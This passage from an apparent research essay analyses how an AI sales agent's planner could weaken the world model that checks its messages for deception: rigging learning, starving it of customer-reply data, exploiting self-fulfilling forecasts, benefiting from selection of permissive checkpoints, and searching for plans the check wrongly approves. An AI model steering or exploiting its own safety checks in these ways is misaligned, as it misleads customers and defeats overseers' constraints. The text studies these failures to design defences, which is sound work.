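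Engineers could require each plan to pass a check with both the saved model and the new one. The planner would then gain nothing by steering towards a permissive model. An improved model could still add prohibitions, but it could never lift a mistaken one. If today's model wrongly classifies a harmless message as misleading, the message stays forbidden however much the agent learns, and such mistakes accumulate if engineers keep every old model in the check.

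*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) finds a similar difficulty in deciding whether people's earlier or later preferences should count when an AI system can influence them. It compares eight notions of alignment and shows that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be impractically cautious. World models, unlike preferences, can be compared for accuracy, which gives some reason to trust the later one. But accuracy at predicting sales is not enough to justify that trust, as the response model shows.

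The main advantage of a planner that assumes its model won't change is that it has no reason to resist improvements to the model. But it plans badly when an improvement is coming. It might spend two months' budget preparing a campaign that the current model classifies as honest, even though the next model will probably detect that it is misleading and block it. The planner also won't protect the model from a corrupted data file, because it gives no weight to the model's future.

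This remedy is also in tension with training for accuracy. A sufficiently accurate world model would predict its own retraining and the later planner's behaviour, but the planner must instead assume, falsely, that the current model will stay in use. Designers have to build in this false assumption and make sure that later training does not remove it.

A short horizon leaves the path from action to later model in place, but the planner does not count the rewards it leads to. The horizon has to end before the next model comes into use, so a system that retrains daily needs a horizon of less than a day. Discounting future sales is a weaker version of this. If next month's sales count for a fraction γ of this month's, the planner gains 1.5γ − 0.5 by steering, which is positive for any γ above one third. If steering loses no sales this month, the planner gains from it at any positive γ.

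A planner that counts only this month's results also gives up useful long-term work. It would not run a customer survey that costs 0.5, even if the survey would improve the next model enough to raise the value of the honest plan from 7 to 9. Engineers can order the survey themselves, but they have to recognize such opportunities without the planner's help.

### Learning that the planner cannot influence

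The remedies so far change the planner or the check but not the learning process. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, instead look for learning processes that an agent cannot manipulate. They study agents that learn their reward function while acting, but their definitions also apply to learning the world model that a check will use.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if what it learns depends only on facts about the environment. The agent's actions can reveal those facts but cannot change the answer. Let h be the history of actions and observations, μ a possible environment, and R a reward function. The condition is that some rule P(R | μ) exists for which

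P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all environments μ. A weaker property, unriggability, requires only that the agent's choice of policy does not change the expected result of learning. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

Their running example is a child who learns which career to value by asking a parent. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if banking is the career to value, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is. If the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother even if asking her reduces the outcome's value by 1 under either goal.

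In a simulation, an agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" avoided asking either. It stayed officially undecided and went directly to collect the banker's money. This earned it 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 by the correct goal, under which it could have earned 0.9. The sales agent could similarly gain by never collecting the data that would teach its model what customers believe.

Unriggability would fix the chance of the response model at 10% whatever the agent did, so the agent would gain nothing by trying to change that chance. But unriggability constrains only the average. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player whose colour depends on a coin toss and whose reward is for that colour to win. If the player can swap the two rewards before the toss, each reward is still equally likely, but the player now gets its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than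 winning.

A sales agent could do something similar with timing. Suppose demand next month is equally likely to be high or low, and retraining produces the response model only if demand is low. Misleading customers gains the agent 1 when demand is low and 5 when it is high. If the agent can make retraining produce the response model only when demand is high instead, the probability of getting that model stays at 50%, but the expected gain rises from 0.5 to 2.5.

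Proper Bayesian updating comes close to being uninfluenceable, which counts in favour of Scientist AI's choice of target. An agent that shares the predictor's beliefs cannot expect an honest experiment to raise or lower a probability on average. If it expected an increase, the probability should already be higher. A trained network of limited size does not have this guarantee. As noted earlier, it may drop the variables for customers' beliefs because the records stop at the sale, even though nothing about those beliefs has changed.

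Even if the model updates exactly, the planner can gain from gathering information when the check has a threshold. Suppose the check rejects any message with more than a 20% chance of causing a false belief, and the model currently puts the chance at 30%. The planner can run a survey that is equally likely to move the estimate to 20% or 40%. The average is still 30%, but the message now has a 50% chance of passing the check. Either estimate follows correctly from the evidence, and the planner has influenced only what the model gets evidence about. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* likewise concludes that uninfluenceable learning leaves agents with incentives to acquire information, possibly by unacceptable means such as forcibly interrogating the user.

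Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent's goal is whatever instruction an envelope will contain in an hour, so the agent can write the instruction itself. If the goal is instead whatever the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing in it doesn't change the goal. For the sales agent, the check would use the model that training would have produced if a fixed, harmless policy had written the messages.

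Someone has to estimate that model, and the estimate may miss real improvements. If the agent's own messages reveal a new way in which customers misunderstand warranties, a model based on the harmless policy would never have learned about it. More generally, Armstrong and colleagues argue that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what the terms in their instructions refer to. For a constraint on deception, they would have to fix how the model may learn about belief before knowing which corrections it will need.

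*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* suggests a compromise in which the agent uses uninfluenceable learning but ignores possible changes to the learning process. The agent can then plan for what it may learn, and it has no reason to stop engineers from repairing the process. If this were applied to a world model, the planner could anticipate new evidence to some extent but would be indifferent to a redesign of the training. It would still not protect the training process from accidents.

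A cruder way to approximate the envelope instruction is to toss a coin to decide whose records the model learns from. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues describes such a scheme, the counterfactual oracle, for question-answering systems. The coin decides whether people read the system's answer or reward the system for accuracy. Because the system is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, it never has both a reason to influence the world and the means to do so.

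For the sales agent, the engineers could toss a coin each month to decide whether the agent or a fixed script writes the messages, and train the model only on records from the script's months. This removes the direct route from the agent's messages to the training data, but the model loses about half its records and never learns from the agent's messages, which are the ones that most need checking. Customers also remember what the agent told them last month, so some of its influence will still reach the records from the script's months.

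## Can the planner shape the model through the data it produces?

A world model trained only for accuracy becomes accurate about the data it receives. In most agents, the planner's actions produce much of that data, so the planner can influence the model without changing the training signal or falsifying any records.

### How a variable stops paying for itself

An agent's actions determine which situations arise. For example, a sales agent that writes only to existing customers produces no records of how new customers read a warranty. The agent's actions also affect what gets measured. A purchase leaves a record automatically, but a customer's belief leaves one only if the customer writes back, complains or answers a survey. As with Dreamer, the trained model then keeps a distinction only if doing so lowers the loss on the records that exist.

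The belief model's loss of 0.50 and the response model's loss of 0.52 are averages over all records. Suppose 25% of the records include a later reply from the customer. On those, the belief model's loss is lower by 0.11, because beliefs help to predict what customers write. On the rest, its loss is higher by 0.01, because the belief variables use up capacity. If f is the share of records with a reply, the belief model's advantage is

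0.11f − 0.01(1 − f) = 0.12f − 0.01

This comes to 0.02 when f is 25% and falls to zero when f is one twelfth, about 8%. The agent could lower f by moving its customers to a channel that takes no replies and never asking them what they understood. If f drops to 5%, the response model has the lower loss, by 0.004. A rule that compares only accuracy then picks the response model, and the misleading plan passes the check, even though every record is true and the customers' beliefs affect their purchases as much as before.

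This can happen even if the planner foresees none of it. Questions take time and sometimes lose a sale, so an agent that simply maximizes sales may stop asking them. A planner that foresees the retraining also has the incentive described in the previous section.

### Experiments on who collects the data

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it matters which agent collects the data. The researchers trained DreamerV3 on 31 simulated tasks. An "active" agent gathered its own experience, a "passive" agent learned from the active agent's complete records, and a "tandem" agent received the same training batches as the active agent in the same order. The passive and tandem agents usually did worse than the active agent, and their world models made much larger errors in the situations those agents reached. In a maze, a typical spot on the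 active agent's final route appeared 650 times in the records, compared with 54.5 times for a spot on the passive agent's route and 37 for one on the tandem agent's. The shared experience mostly covered the places that the active agent chose to go.

Chen and colleagues attribute the active agent's success to self-correction. A policy heads for situations where the model predicts high reward, and if the prediction was too optimistic, the new records correct it. For a constrained planner, this process can't correct a check that wrongly forbids a plan, because the agent never tries the plan and so no record exposes the mistake. If the check wrongly permits a plan, the agent may try it often, but the records expose the mistake only if somebody measures the harm.

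A robot experiment came closer to isolating the policy's effect on the model. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained two world models of a robot arm pushing a T-shaped block. Both models learned from the same human demonstrations, and each learned from another 200 recordings of the robot's own attempts. One model's recordings came from an early version of the policy, whose behavior was more varied, and the other's came from the final, narrower version. On 100 test attempts by versions in between, the model with the more varied data predicted the next four video frames better, with a signal-to-noise score of 27.9 decibels against 26.8, or roughly a fifth less squared error. It kept a similar lead over the following four frames. The early policy also succeeded more often at the task, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

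Narrow data can also make a model ignore the action it is supposed to evaluate. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) describes a model trained on 150 expert trajectories in a small four-room environment. Whatever action the researchers gave it, the model predicted roughly what the expert would have done. When trained on 300,000 trajectories from the same source, it responded to actions almost perfectly. A check built on the model trained with less data would be useless for unusual plans. For example, if a sales agent usually sends honest messages, a model with this fault would predict the results of an honest message even when given a misleading one.

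These experiments show that the policy that gathers the data affects what the model can predict, even when the loss stays the same. They measured prediction and task performance, and didn't test whether a constraint loses its meaning.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Forecasts can also change the world that later supplies the data. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that influence what they predict. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that arises when people use model θ. The model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on that data:

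θ = argmin over θ′ of Risk(θ′, D(θ))

Retraining on the data that a stable model produces therefore gives the same model back.

Suppose the sales agent wants to use the phrase "extended cover", and the check rejects any phrase with more than a 20% chance of causing a false belief. If the phrase becomes common, customers learn what it means and 10% misread it. If it stays rare, 90% of the customers who come across it misread it.

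| Forecast of misreading | What the check does | Actual rate | Does the forecast come true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Approves, and the phrase becomes common | 10% | Yes |
| 15% | Approves, and the phrase becomes common | 10% | No |
| 50% | Rejects, and the phrase stays rare | 90% | No |
| 90% | Rejects, and the phrase stays rare | 90% | Yes |

Predictions of 10% and 90% are both stable because each matches the rate it brings about. As in the random walk, accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, since each has an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

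The tie is easy to break in a harmful way. If the rate for a rare phrase were 60%, a forecast of 60% would still match reality, but its expected squared error would be 0.24, because the outcomes are harder to predict. A learner rewarded for its realized score would then favor a forecast of 10%, because it leads to a more predictable world. This is a form of steering, even though both forecasts are honest.

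Repeated retraining does not favour one self-fulfilling forecast over another, because each round fits the model to data from the previous round and gives no credit for changing the data. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) includes it among the methods that can reach accurate forecasts without this preference. The first forecast then determines which self-fulfilling forecast the model reaches. In the example, a first forecast of 15% leads to 10%, and a first forecast of 50% leads to 90%.

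Machine-learning researchers often look not just for a stable model but for the "performatively optimal" one, which has the lowest loss after counting its own effect on the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that methods for finding stable points can settle on the model with the highest such loss. This is a serious defect for a company that wants good forecasts, but the usual fix is to optimize the forecast's effect on the world, which consequence-invariant training rules out.

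Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model. The version of the theorem in the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) requires ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond, γ the curvature of the loss, and β its smoothness. For squared error, this means a one-point change in the forecast must move the actual rate by less than one point. A pass-or-fail check can easily break this condition. In the example, raising the forecast from 20% to 21% raises the actual rate by 80 points.

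A planner can use this dependence on the starting point. If it first sends the phrase only to long-standing customers who already know it, the early records will show a misreading rate of about 10%. If the model applies that rate to everyone, the phrase passes the check. The phrase then spreads, and the forecast comes true for the other customers too.

### Leaving the choice to an outer program

Scientist AI separates predicting what a forecast would cause from deciding which forecast to release. Bengio and colleagues treat a released forecast as an intervention, written do(·), meaning that something outside the predictor sets the forecast's value. In the example, the predictor would estimate separately what happens if the system releases 10%, 50% or 90%, giving 10%, 90% and 90% respectively. Requirement 3.28 stops any training signal from passing back through the released forecast to the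 predictor. Supposing that a forecast is released may change the predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past.

A forecast q for a statement y in context x is consistent if the predictor still endorses it after taking its release into account:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

Both 10% and 90% meet this condition, so the scaffold has to choose between them. Under Requirement 5.19, it must use explicit, audited criteria.

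Sometimes no forecast matches the outcome it leads to. Suppose a different phrase misleads 40% of customers, but only 10% if the agent adds a clarifying line, and the agent adds the line only when the forecast exceeds 20%. A forecast of 40% leads the agent to add the line, which lowers the rate to 10%, but a forecast of 10% leads it to drop the line, which raises the rate back to 40%. Retraining would alternate between the two forecasts indefinitely. The scaffold can instead release the forecast closest to the rate that would result from it. In whole percentages, that forecast is 21%, which is 11 points too high.

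This arrangement keeps the choice out of the predictor's training, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good choice. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to prefer a consistent forecast with a lower predicted probability of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that it could choose without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. That rule cannot choose between forecasts of 10% and 90%, because they commit equally, and in the variant with 60% it would pick 60%.

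Even criteria concerned with harm can favor different forecasts. Suppose that if the check approves "extended cover", the agent uses it in 1,000 messages a month and 100 customers (10%) misread it. If the check rejects the phrase, it appears only in 50 old leaflets, and 45 customers (90%) misread it. Minimizing the number of misled customers means releasing the forecast of 90%, while minimizing the rate of misreading means releasing the forecast of 10%. The planner would prefer the 10% forecast, since it could then use the phrase.

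Requirement 5.19 gives examples of acceptable criteria but does not specify who writes or audits them. If the company that profits from the sales writes the criterion, it could choose the one about rates, which sounds protective but permits the profitable phrase. A reasonable safeguard would be to have people with no stake in the sales set the criterion before anyone works out which forecast it favours.

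### Taking data collection away from the planner

Fixing the dataset prevents the planner from influencing the model during training. But as the passive agents showed, a model trained on data its own planner did not collect may be unreliable in situations that planner reaches. Chen and colleagues found that these agents generally recovered when about 10% of their data came from their own actions. In a more selective version, an agent gathered new data only when its model's error on new attempts exceeded 1.35 times its error on stored records. This reduced the average share of data from the agent's own actions to 5.67%, with similar performance.

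A 6% share of the records would give the sales agent little influence over the average loss. If the other 94% come from the original dataset and the agent's records contain no replies, f falls from 25% to 23.5%, and the belief model keeps an advantage of 0.018. The agent would have to produce more than two-thirds of all records before the response model had the advantage. This protection fails for anything only the agent does. If it starts making voice calls, for instance, all records of voice calls will be its own.

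Designers can also have a separate policy collect the data. In some experiments, Chen and colleagues used a policy that sought out situations where several predictive models disagreed. Passive agents trained on its records usually did better than the active agent that gathered them. But on difficult tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run using camera images, these records led to much worse performance than records gathered in pursuit of the task. A collector that pursued both aims could do better, but the planner's objective would then influence the choice of data again.

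Collecting data where the models disagree can also miss a variable that all of them lack. If every model links messages directly to purchases, none of them predicts beliefs, so they can't disagree about them, and the collector has no reason to survey people about what they believe.

Robotics researchers often add failures to the training data deliberately. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) identifies the lack of varied behaviour in expert demonstrations as a significant source of false predictions. Its dataset adds non-expert behaviour, some of it by people, and trajectories chosen because a separate measure predicts that the model will get them wrong. *WorldGuide* (2026) uses noisy controls, scripted errors and half-trained policies. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) further trains existing robot models on alternative actions whose results the researchers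 verified by executing them. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) deliberately includes the policy's own failed attempts, so the model's data again depends on the policy.

A sales company can't ethically do the same, because recording how customers respond to misleading messages would mean misleading some of them. But it can measure more of what happens after honest messages. Engineers could survey a random 10% of customers, chosen without the agent's input. If everyone replied, f would stay just above the 8% threshold, but if only half did, f would be 5% and training would favour the response model. Engineers could give the replies extra weight in the loss, which amounts to deciding in advance that beliefs are worth modelling.

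### Training on forecasts that nobody used

Counterfactual training, as in the coin-toss scheme described earlier, scores a forecast only if it stayed sealed and nobody could act on it. Someone still has to decide what happens in the sealed cases. If the company uses "extended cover" by default, the sealed records will show 10% misreading, and if it avoids the phrase, they will show 90%. Either forecast will come true when released, so whoever sets the default effectively chooses between them. In the clarifying-line example, a default that omits the line teaches the model to forecast 40% misreading. Releasing that forecast leads the company to add the line, and the actual rate is 10%. Training never corrects this error, because it never scores a released forecast.

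Scientist AI can instead query its predictor about hypothetical releases of a forecast. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy cases where a forecast influences the outcome and adding the results to the dataset, so that the predictor learns what a release does. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring accurate answers to such counterfactual questions remains an open problem. Toy cases may also be a poor guide to how customers react when a real purchase depends on the forecast.

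### Influence between training runs

A predictor would soon be out of date without new data, and Scientist AI allows later training runs to learn from outcomes observed after deployment. Bengio and colleagues argue that the current run cannot reward attempts to manipulate future data, since it trains only on a fixed dataset. This is a good answer to the worry that the predictor will learn to manipulate its own data. But the sales agent's planner is outside the predictor and may benefit from what the next run learns.

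The effect can build up slowly. Suppose each month's new records equal 20% of the original dataset and none of them contains a reply. After n months, f is 25% divided by 1 + 0.2n. It falls to the threshold of one twelfth after ten months, and in the eleventh the response model becomes more accurate than the belief model. Each run uses a fixed dataset without regard to sales, yet the sequence of runs ends with the model that permits the misleading plan. Wang and colleagues treat feedback and update as a separate stage in their analysis of world-model safety, partly because errors can persist through it. In this example, the agent keeps producing records without replies, so the response model is performatively stable and further retraining won't bring back the belief model.

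The 2026 paper includes a condition on data quality, Requirement 3.16, under which the dataset must eventually become as informative about the correct causal model as all the observable variables are. But the paper counts a statement as directly observable only if there is some chance that it will enter the dataset. If the agent ensures that nobody ever surveys its customers, their answers no longer count as observable, and the dataset can meet the requirement without them. The paper also models the choice of which records to collect as causally exogenous, meaning that nothing else in the model causes it. That assumption fails once the agent's actions affect what people record.

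Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberately engineered data from their argument. They expect such engineering to be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident. The sales agent's task is easier because it only has to stop asking questions, which it may do just to save time.

The source and date on contextualized records would help engineers identify the records the agent influenced and limit their share of the dataset. Engineers could also test each new model on customer replies gathered before the agent was deployed. The response model's loss on those replies is 0.11 higher, so the test would reveal the change even if the average loss had improved. Old replies become less useful as customers and products change, so engineers would have to keep collecting new replies without relying on the agent.

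## Can the planner's success decide which world model is kept?

Engineers usually train several world models, using different random starting points or settings, save versions during training (checkpoints), and keep one. If they keep the one that gives the agent its best performance, the planner's success influences the world model, even though they trained every candidate only for accuracy on fixed data.

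### Twenty equally accurate models

Suppose the sales agent's engineers train twenty models, each with a loss of 0.50. Eighteen represent customers' beliefs well enough for the check to catch the misleading plan. The other two happen to have a narrower concept of belief, so the plan passes the check. The engineers test the agent with each model and rank the models by sales. The agent earns 10 with each of the two permissive models and 7 with each of the others, so the permissive models rank first.

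Picking a model at random would have given a 10% chance of a permissive one, but ranking by sales guarantees it. No gradient favoured those two models, because training had finished before anyone measured sales. The ranking works like the coupled loss with a tiny λ, which affects the choice between models only when they are equally accurate.

Real sales figures are noisy, which weakens the effect. If the chance variation in each trial follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a permissive model still ranks first about 96% of the time. With a standard deviation of 3, as large as the gain, it ranks first about 40% of the time, which is still four times the rate for a random pick.

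Larger searches are riskier. If each model has a 1% chance of being permissive and sales are measured exactly, the winner is permissive 18% of the time with twenty candidates and 78% of the time with 150. But a model with a given fault can win only if it is among the candidates, so choosing among N models multiplies the fault's probability by at most N. A single choice among twenty is therefore unlikely to select a one-in-a-million fault. Repeated rounds can go well beyond this limit if each round starts from the previous winners, because small faults can then accumulate.

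### Where engineers make these choices

Engineers also search over architectures and hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn. These choices can affect later models too. Suppose engineers choose an architecture with a small internal state because its models leave out customers' beliefs, which lets the planner make more sales. Later models with that architecture will also tend to leave out those beliefs, even if the engineers never consider sales again.

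Choosing which version of a model to release is also a form of selection. *Paritok-4B* (2026) gives an example from outside world modelling. It describes a system that shortens the text a coding agent has to read. The final checkpoint had better text-similarity scores, but the developers released an earlier one, partly because only that one passed all four tests on real workloads. This was a sensible way to choose a useful tool, but in the sales case, a similar test on real customers would favour the permissive models.

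Developers might try one model at a time rather than compare several side by side, and retrain from a new starting point until sales look good. If they require sales of 10 and one model in ten is permissive, they will stop after ten attempts on average and keep a permissive model.

A team may also discard a world model because the agent "refuses too much". Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 messages, of which 200 would mislead. Under one model, the check blocks 250 messages, 190 of them misleading. Under another, it blocks 60, of which 50 are misleading. The second model cuts the refusal rate from 25% to 6% and blocks 10 harmless messages instead of 60, but it lets through 150 misleading messages instead of 10. A team that hears only from users whose messages were blocked will probably prefer it. To find out which model is better, someone has to review a sample of the approved messages as well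 as the blocked ones.

### An outer loop that revealed a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues studied selection of this kind in 2020, using toy environments without constraints. In one, a learner repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

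Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 1/2 but lowers the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers wanted a myopic learner, so they gave future rewards no weight. Such a learner should defect, and without an outer loop the learners almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly varies the learning rates. The researchers ranked learners only by their reward at the interval's last step. With large populations and short intervals, many learners now cooperated, although the rule that trained each one was still myopic.

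This happened even when the interval was a single step, so looking further ahead could not fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picked up a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time and so receives a higher reward. To test the effect of looking ahead separately, they used an outer loop that maximized total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only with intervals longer than one step. Q-learning, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards, could also pick up the correlation. In 10 of 30 runs it cooperated most of the time, though only from specially chosen starting conditions.

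A second environment is closer to world modelling. The learner forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes constant at the next step. This raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 now but lowers it later. Ordinary gradient training did not produce this behaviour, while population-based training often did.

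The third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them, and those who disliked its choices used it less. Every ten steps, the outer loop copied the recommenders that best predicted readers' clicks. Over 20 runs, this selection improved accuracy and made both the readership and readers' interests change faster. The additional change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. The outer loop selected for predictive accuracy, not clicks or revenue, so the additional change is an example of the steering towards a more predictable world described earlier.

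The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners among parallel copies of the environment, so a learner that makes its environment easier leaves the benefit to the next learner. In the two small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with small populations and short intervals. Context swapping failed in the news simulation. Krueger and colleagues think this happened because the copies drifted apart, so that a recommender suited to one copy didn't suit the next.

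For the sales agent, the engineers could rotate models among separate groups of customers, so that a model would no longer benefit from making its own customers more predictable. But this would not stop selection for permissive models, because a permissive model gets its extra 3 in the same month as the misleading message, whichever group it is assigned to.

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) examines a related kind of feedback that does not involve selection between models. A language model's outputs change the world, and those changes affect its later outputs. A model in use can pursue an objective through this loop and cause harmful side effects without further training.

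### How researchers choose world models today

Papers differ on whether to select checkpoints by the planner's success. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) compares checkpoints every 2,000 updates on the same 256 recorded sequences, keeps the one with the lowest prediction error, and only then measures task success. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026), which concerns learned planning more generally, ranks checkpoints by how many validation problems they solve and reports the best of five runs.

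Other methods use the planner's results less directly. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) accepts or rejects checkpoints using two measures of how consistently a model's internal states distinguish situations. Neither measure is a task score, but the researchers chose the acceptance thresholds by how well those thresholds matched planning success on some tasks. With thresholds set on two or three tasks, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on the others.

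Researchers have good reason to look at task results. *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, 2025) compared the returns from different ways of choosing among 150 world models. These included validation loss, which is prediction error on recordings held back from training, and off-policy evaluation, which estimates from recordings how well an agent would perform.

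| Simulated robot | Best of 150 | Chosen by validation loss | Chosen by off-policy evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,073 | 821 | 495 |
| Walker | 4,002 | 39 | 3,618 |
| Half cheetah | 6,607 | 5,978 | 4,355 |

Choosing the model by validation loss lost about 10% of the return on the half cheetah and almost all of it on the walker. Yang and colleagues propose trying the agent with a few of the models and using each result to decide which to try next, which took about 20 to 50 trial runs. They note that their method doesn't make the trials safe and suggest adding a separate safety layer. For a constrained agent, that layer would also need its own world model, because if it relied on whichever candidate was on trial, the search would be an efficient way to find a model that lets unsafe actions through.

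Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, found the same problem in a simulated lunar lander. In one run, the planner's return, smoothed over neighbouring checkpoints, peaked at 153 and then collapsed while validation loss kept improving. The collapse happened in five of eight runs with identical code. They screened 108 statistics computed from the models and recorded data, and none reliably predicted it. In an earlier version of the paper, they claimed that one such statistic could be used to select checkpoints, but they withdrew the claim after testing more runs. They now recommend a few trials with the planner in control.

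Reducing a world model's prediction error doesn't always lead to better plans, partly because planners compare plans, and an error that affects every plan equally doesn't change which one they choose. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave different models the same candidate plans and ran every plan in a simulator. Further training reduced prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, but in development tests it significantly improved the choice of plan in only seven. In a cube-moving task, one training method cut the error by 23% without improving the chosen plans on average.

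Task scores can also mislead. Smolyanskiy and Shock chose one policy because it averaged 217 on their test episodes, but it averaged only 190 on new ones, so part of its lead was luck. According to Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, a usable model can also look bad because the planner scores plans at a future point that the planner never reaches before replanning.

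### Choosing without rewarding violations

Bengio and colleagues allow checkpoints to be selected only by measures computed from the fixed dataset. This seems workable for a predictor that answers questions, since the aim is accuracy. But the results above suggest that average prediction error alone is often inadequate for selecting a world model that has to support a planner. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that, in general, no method can match the best possible choice using recorded data alone.

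None of this prevents engineers from using better fixed-data tests. In the example with twenty models, they could use the test suggested earlier, on customer replies gathered before deployment. Suppose this test catches a permissive model 90% of the time and never rejects any of the other eighteen. What the engineers do next matters a great deal:

| How the engineers choose | Chance of a permissive model |
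|---|---|
| At random | 10% |
| Highest sales | 100% |
| Reply test, then highest sales | 19% |
| Reply test, then at random | 1% |
| Reply test, then at random among models with sales of at least 5 | 1% |

Running the reply test and then ranking by sales is riskier than picking at random with no test, because any permissive model that passes the test will be chosen. The last rule uses sales only to reject models with which the agent fails badly. It would have avoided the walker's collapse to 39 without rewarding the extra 3 from misleading customers. But the engineers need to know roughly what an honest agent can earn, because if they set the minimum at 8, only permissive models can pass.

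They could also measure usefulness where the constraint makes no difference. In a simulation with the check switched off, the planner chooses the misleading plan under all twenty models and earns 10, so the permissive models have no advantage. The simulation would need realistic customers, which may be hard to provide, but they could instead use tasks in which honest plans are also the most profitable.

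Another option is to keep several models instead of picking one. Lu and colleagues had the planner score plans by the average of three separately trained models, with a penalty for disagreement. On a block-pushing task, success rose from 89.6% with one model to 92.0%. The main drawback is that running three models takes about three times as long. A majority vote among the twenty sales models would reject the misleading plan 18 to 2, but this check would still fail if most of the models had the same narrow concept of belief.

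### Can developers' preferences be kept out?

Requirement 3.36 bans "any algorithmic signal" that favours a predictor for its consequences. A manager who cancels a model after poor sales is not obviously using an algorithmic signal. Bengio and colleagues' broader ban on selecting successive versions for their consequences would, if taken literally, forbid the manager's decision, but few companies would keep paying for a system that customers had stopped using.

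A company can reduce this influence by having people who don't see the sales figures choose the model, using criteria they set beforehand. It can also record every model it tried, including those it abandoned, because the most that selection can raise the chance of a fault depends on how many models were tried.

Competition can select among models even when no company does. Suppose twenty companies each train one model for accuracy and keep it regardless of how much the agent earns, and two of the models happen to be permissive. Those two companies make more sales and can expand, so a growing share of customers will deal with agents that mislead them. To prevent this, someone outside the companies would have to run the reply test on all twenty models and have the power to bar any that fail from the market.

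## Can a planner get round its constraints with a world model it cannot change?

Suppose the sales agent's engineers have closed every route described so far by training the belief model on data the agent never influenced, choosing it without looking at sales, and then freezing it. The planner can no longer affect the model, but it still searches for the most valuable plan that passes the check. Even if the model is wrong about only a few plans, the search can settle on one that looks good or permitted only because of the model's error. Researchers call this model exploitation.

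### How search magnifies a small error

Suppose the agent can choose among 1,000 honest messages and 1,000 misleading ones, and each misleading message is worth more than any honest one. The check approves all the honest messages and misses 1% of the misleading ones, so about ten misleading messages get through. The planner takes the most valuable message that passes, so it sends one of those ten. With the same check, an agent that picked at random from the approved messages would mislead a customer only about 1% of the time.

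If the check misses each harmful plan independently with probability m, the chance that at least one of N harmful plans passes is 1 − (1 − m)ᴺ:

| Harmful plans searched | Check misses 1% | Check misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |

To keep the chance that any harmful plan passes the check at 1% while the planner searches 1,000 of them, the check could miss only about one in 100,000. The planner does not have to detect the model's errors to find a harmful plan that passes, because the check removes the harmful plans that the model describes correctly and leaves the ones it gets wrong.

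The risk is lower if few harmful plans are worth choosing. If only 50 of the 1,000 misleading messages beat the best honest one, the chance of a harmful choice falls to 39%. This assumes that the check misses each message independently. If a single fault instead determines whether it misses all 1,000 or none, the chance stays at 1% however long the planner searches, but when the fault is present, the agent can send any of them.

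### Longer searches, worse plans

Robotics researchers have known for years that planners exploit learned models. In 2019, Rinu Boney and colleagues described a case in which further planning lowered the true return while the predicted return stayed high. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens with recent world models. They compare it to adjusting an image until a classifier is confident that it shows a cat, even though the image may look nothing like one.

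One of their tests used DINO-WM on a task called Wall, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The planner refines its plan by repeated sampling, as SafeDreamer does. In this test it sampled 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, and Tian and colleagues executed the current plan in the simulator after every round. The plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and 28% when they extended the search to 60, even though the predicted distance from the goal kept falling.

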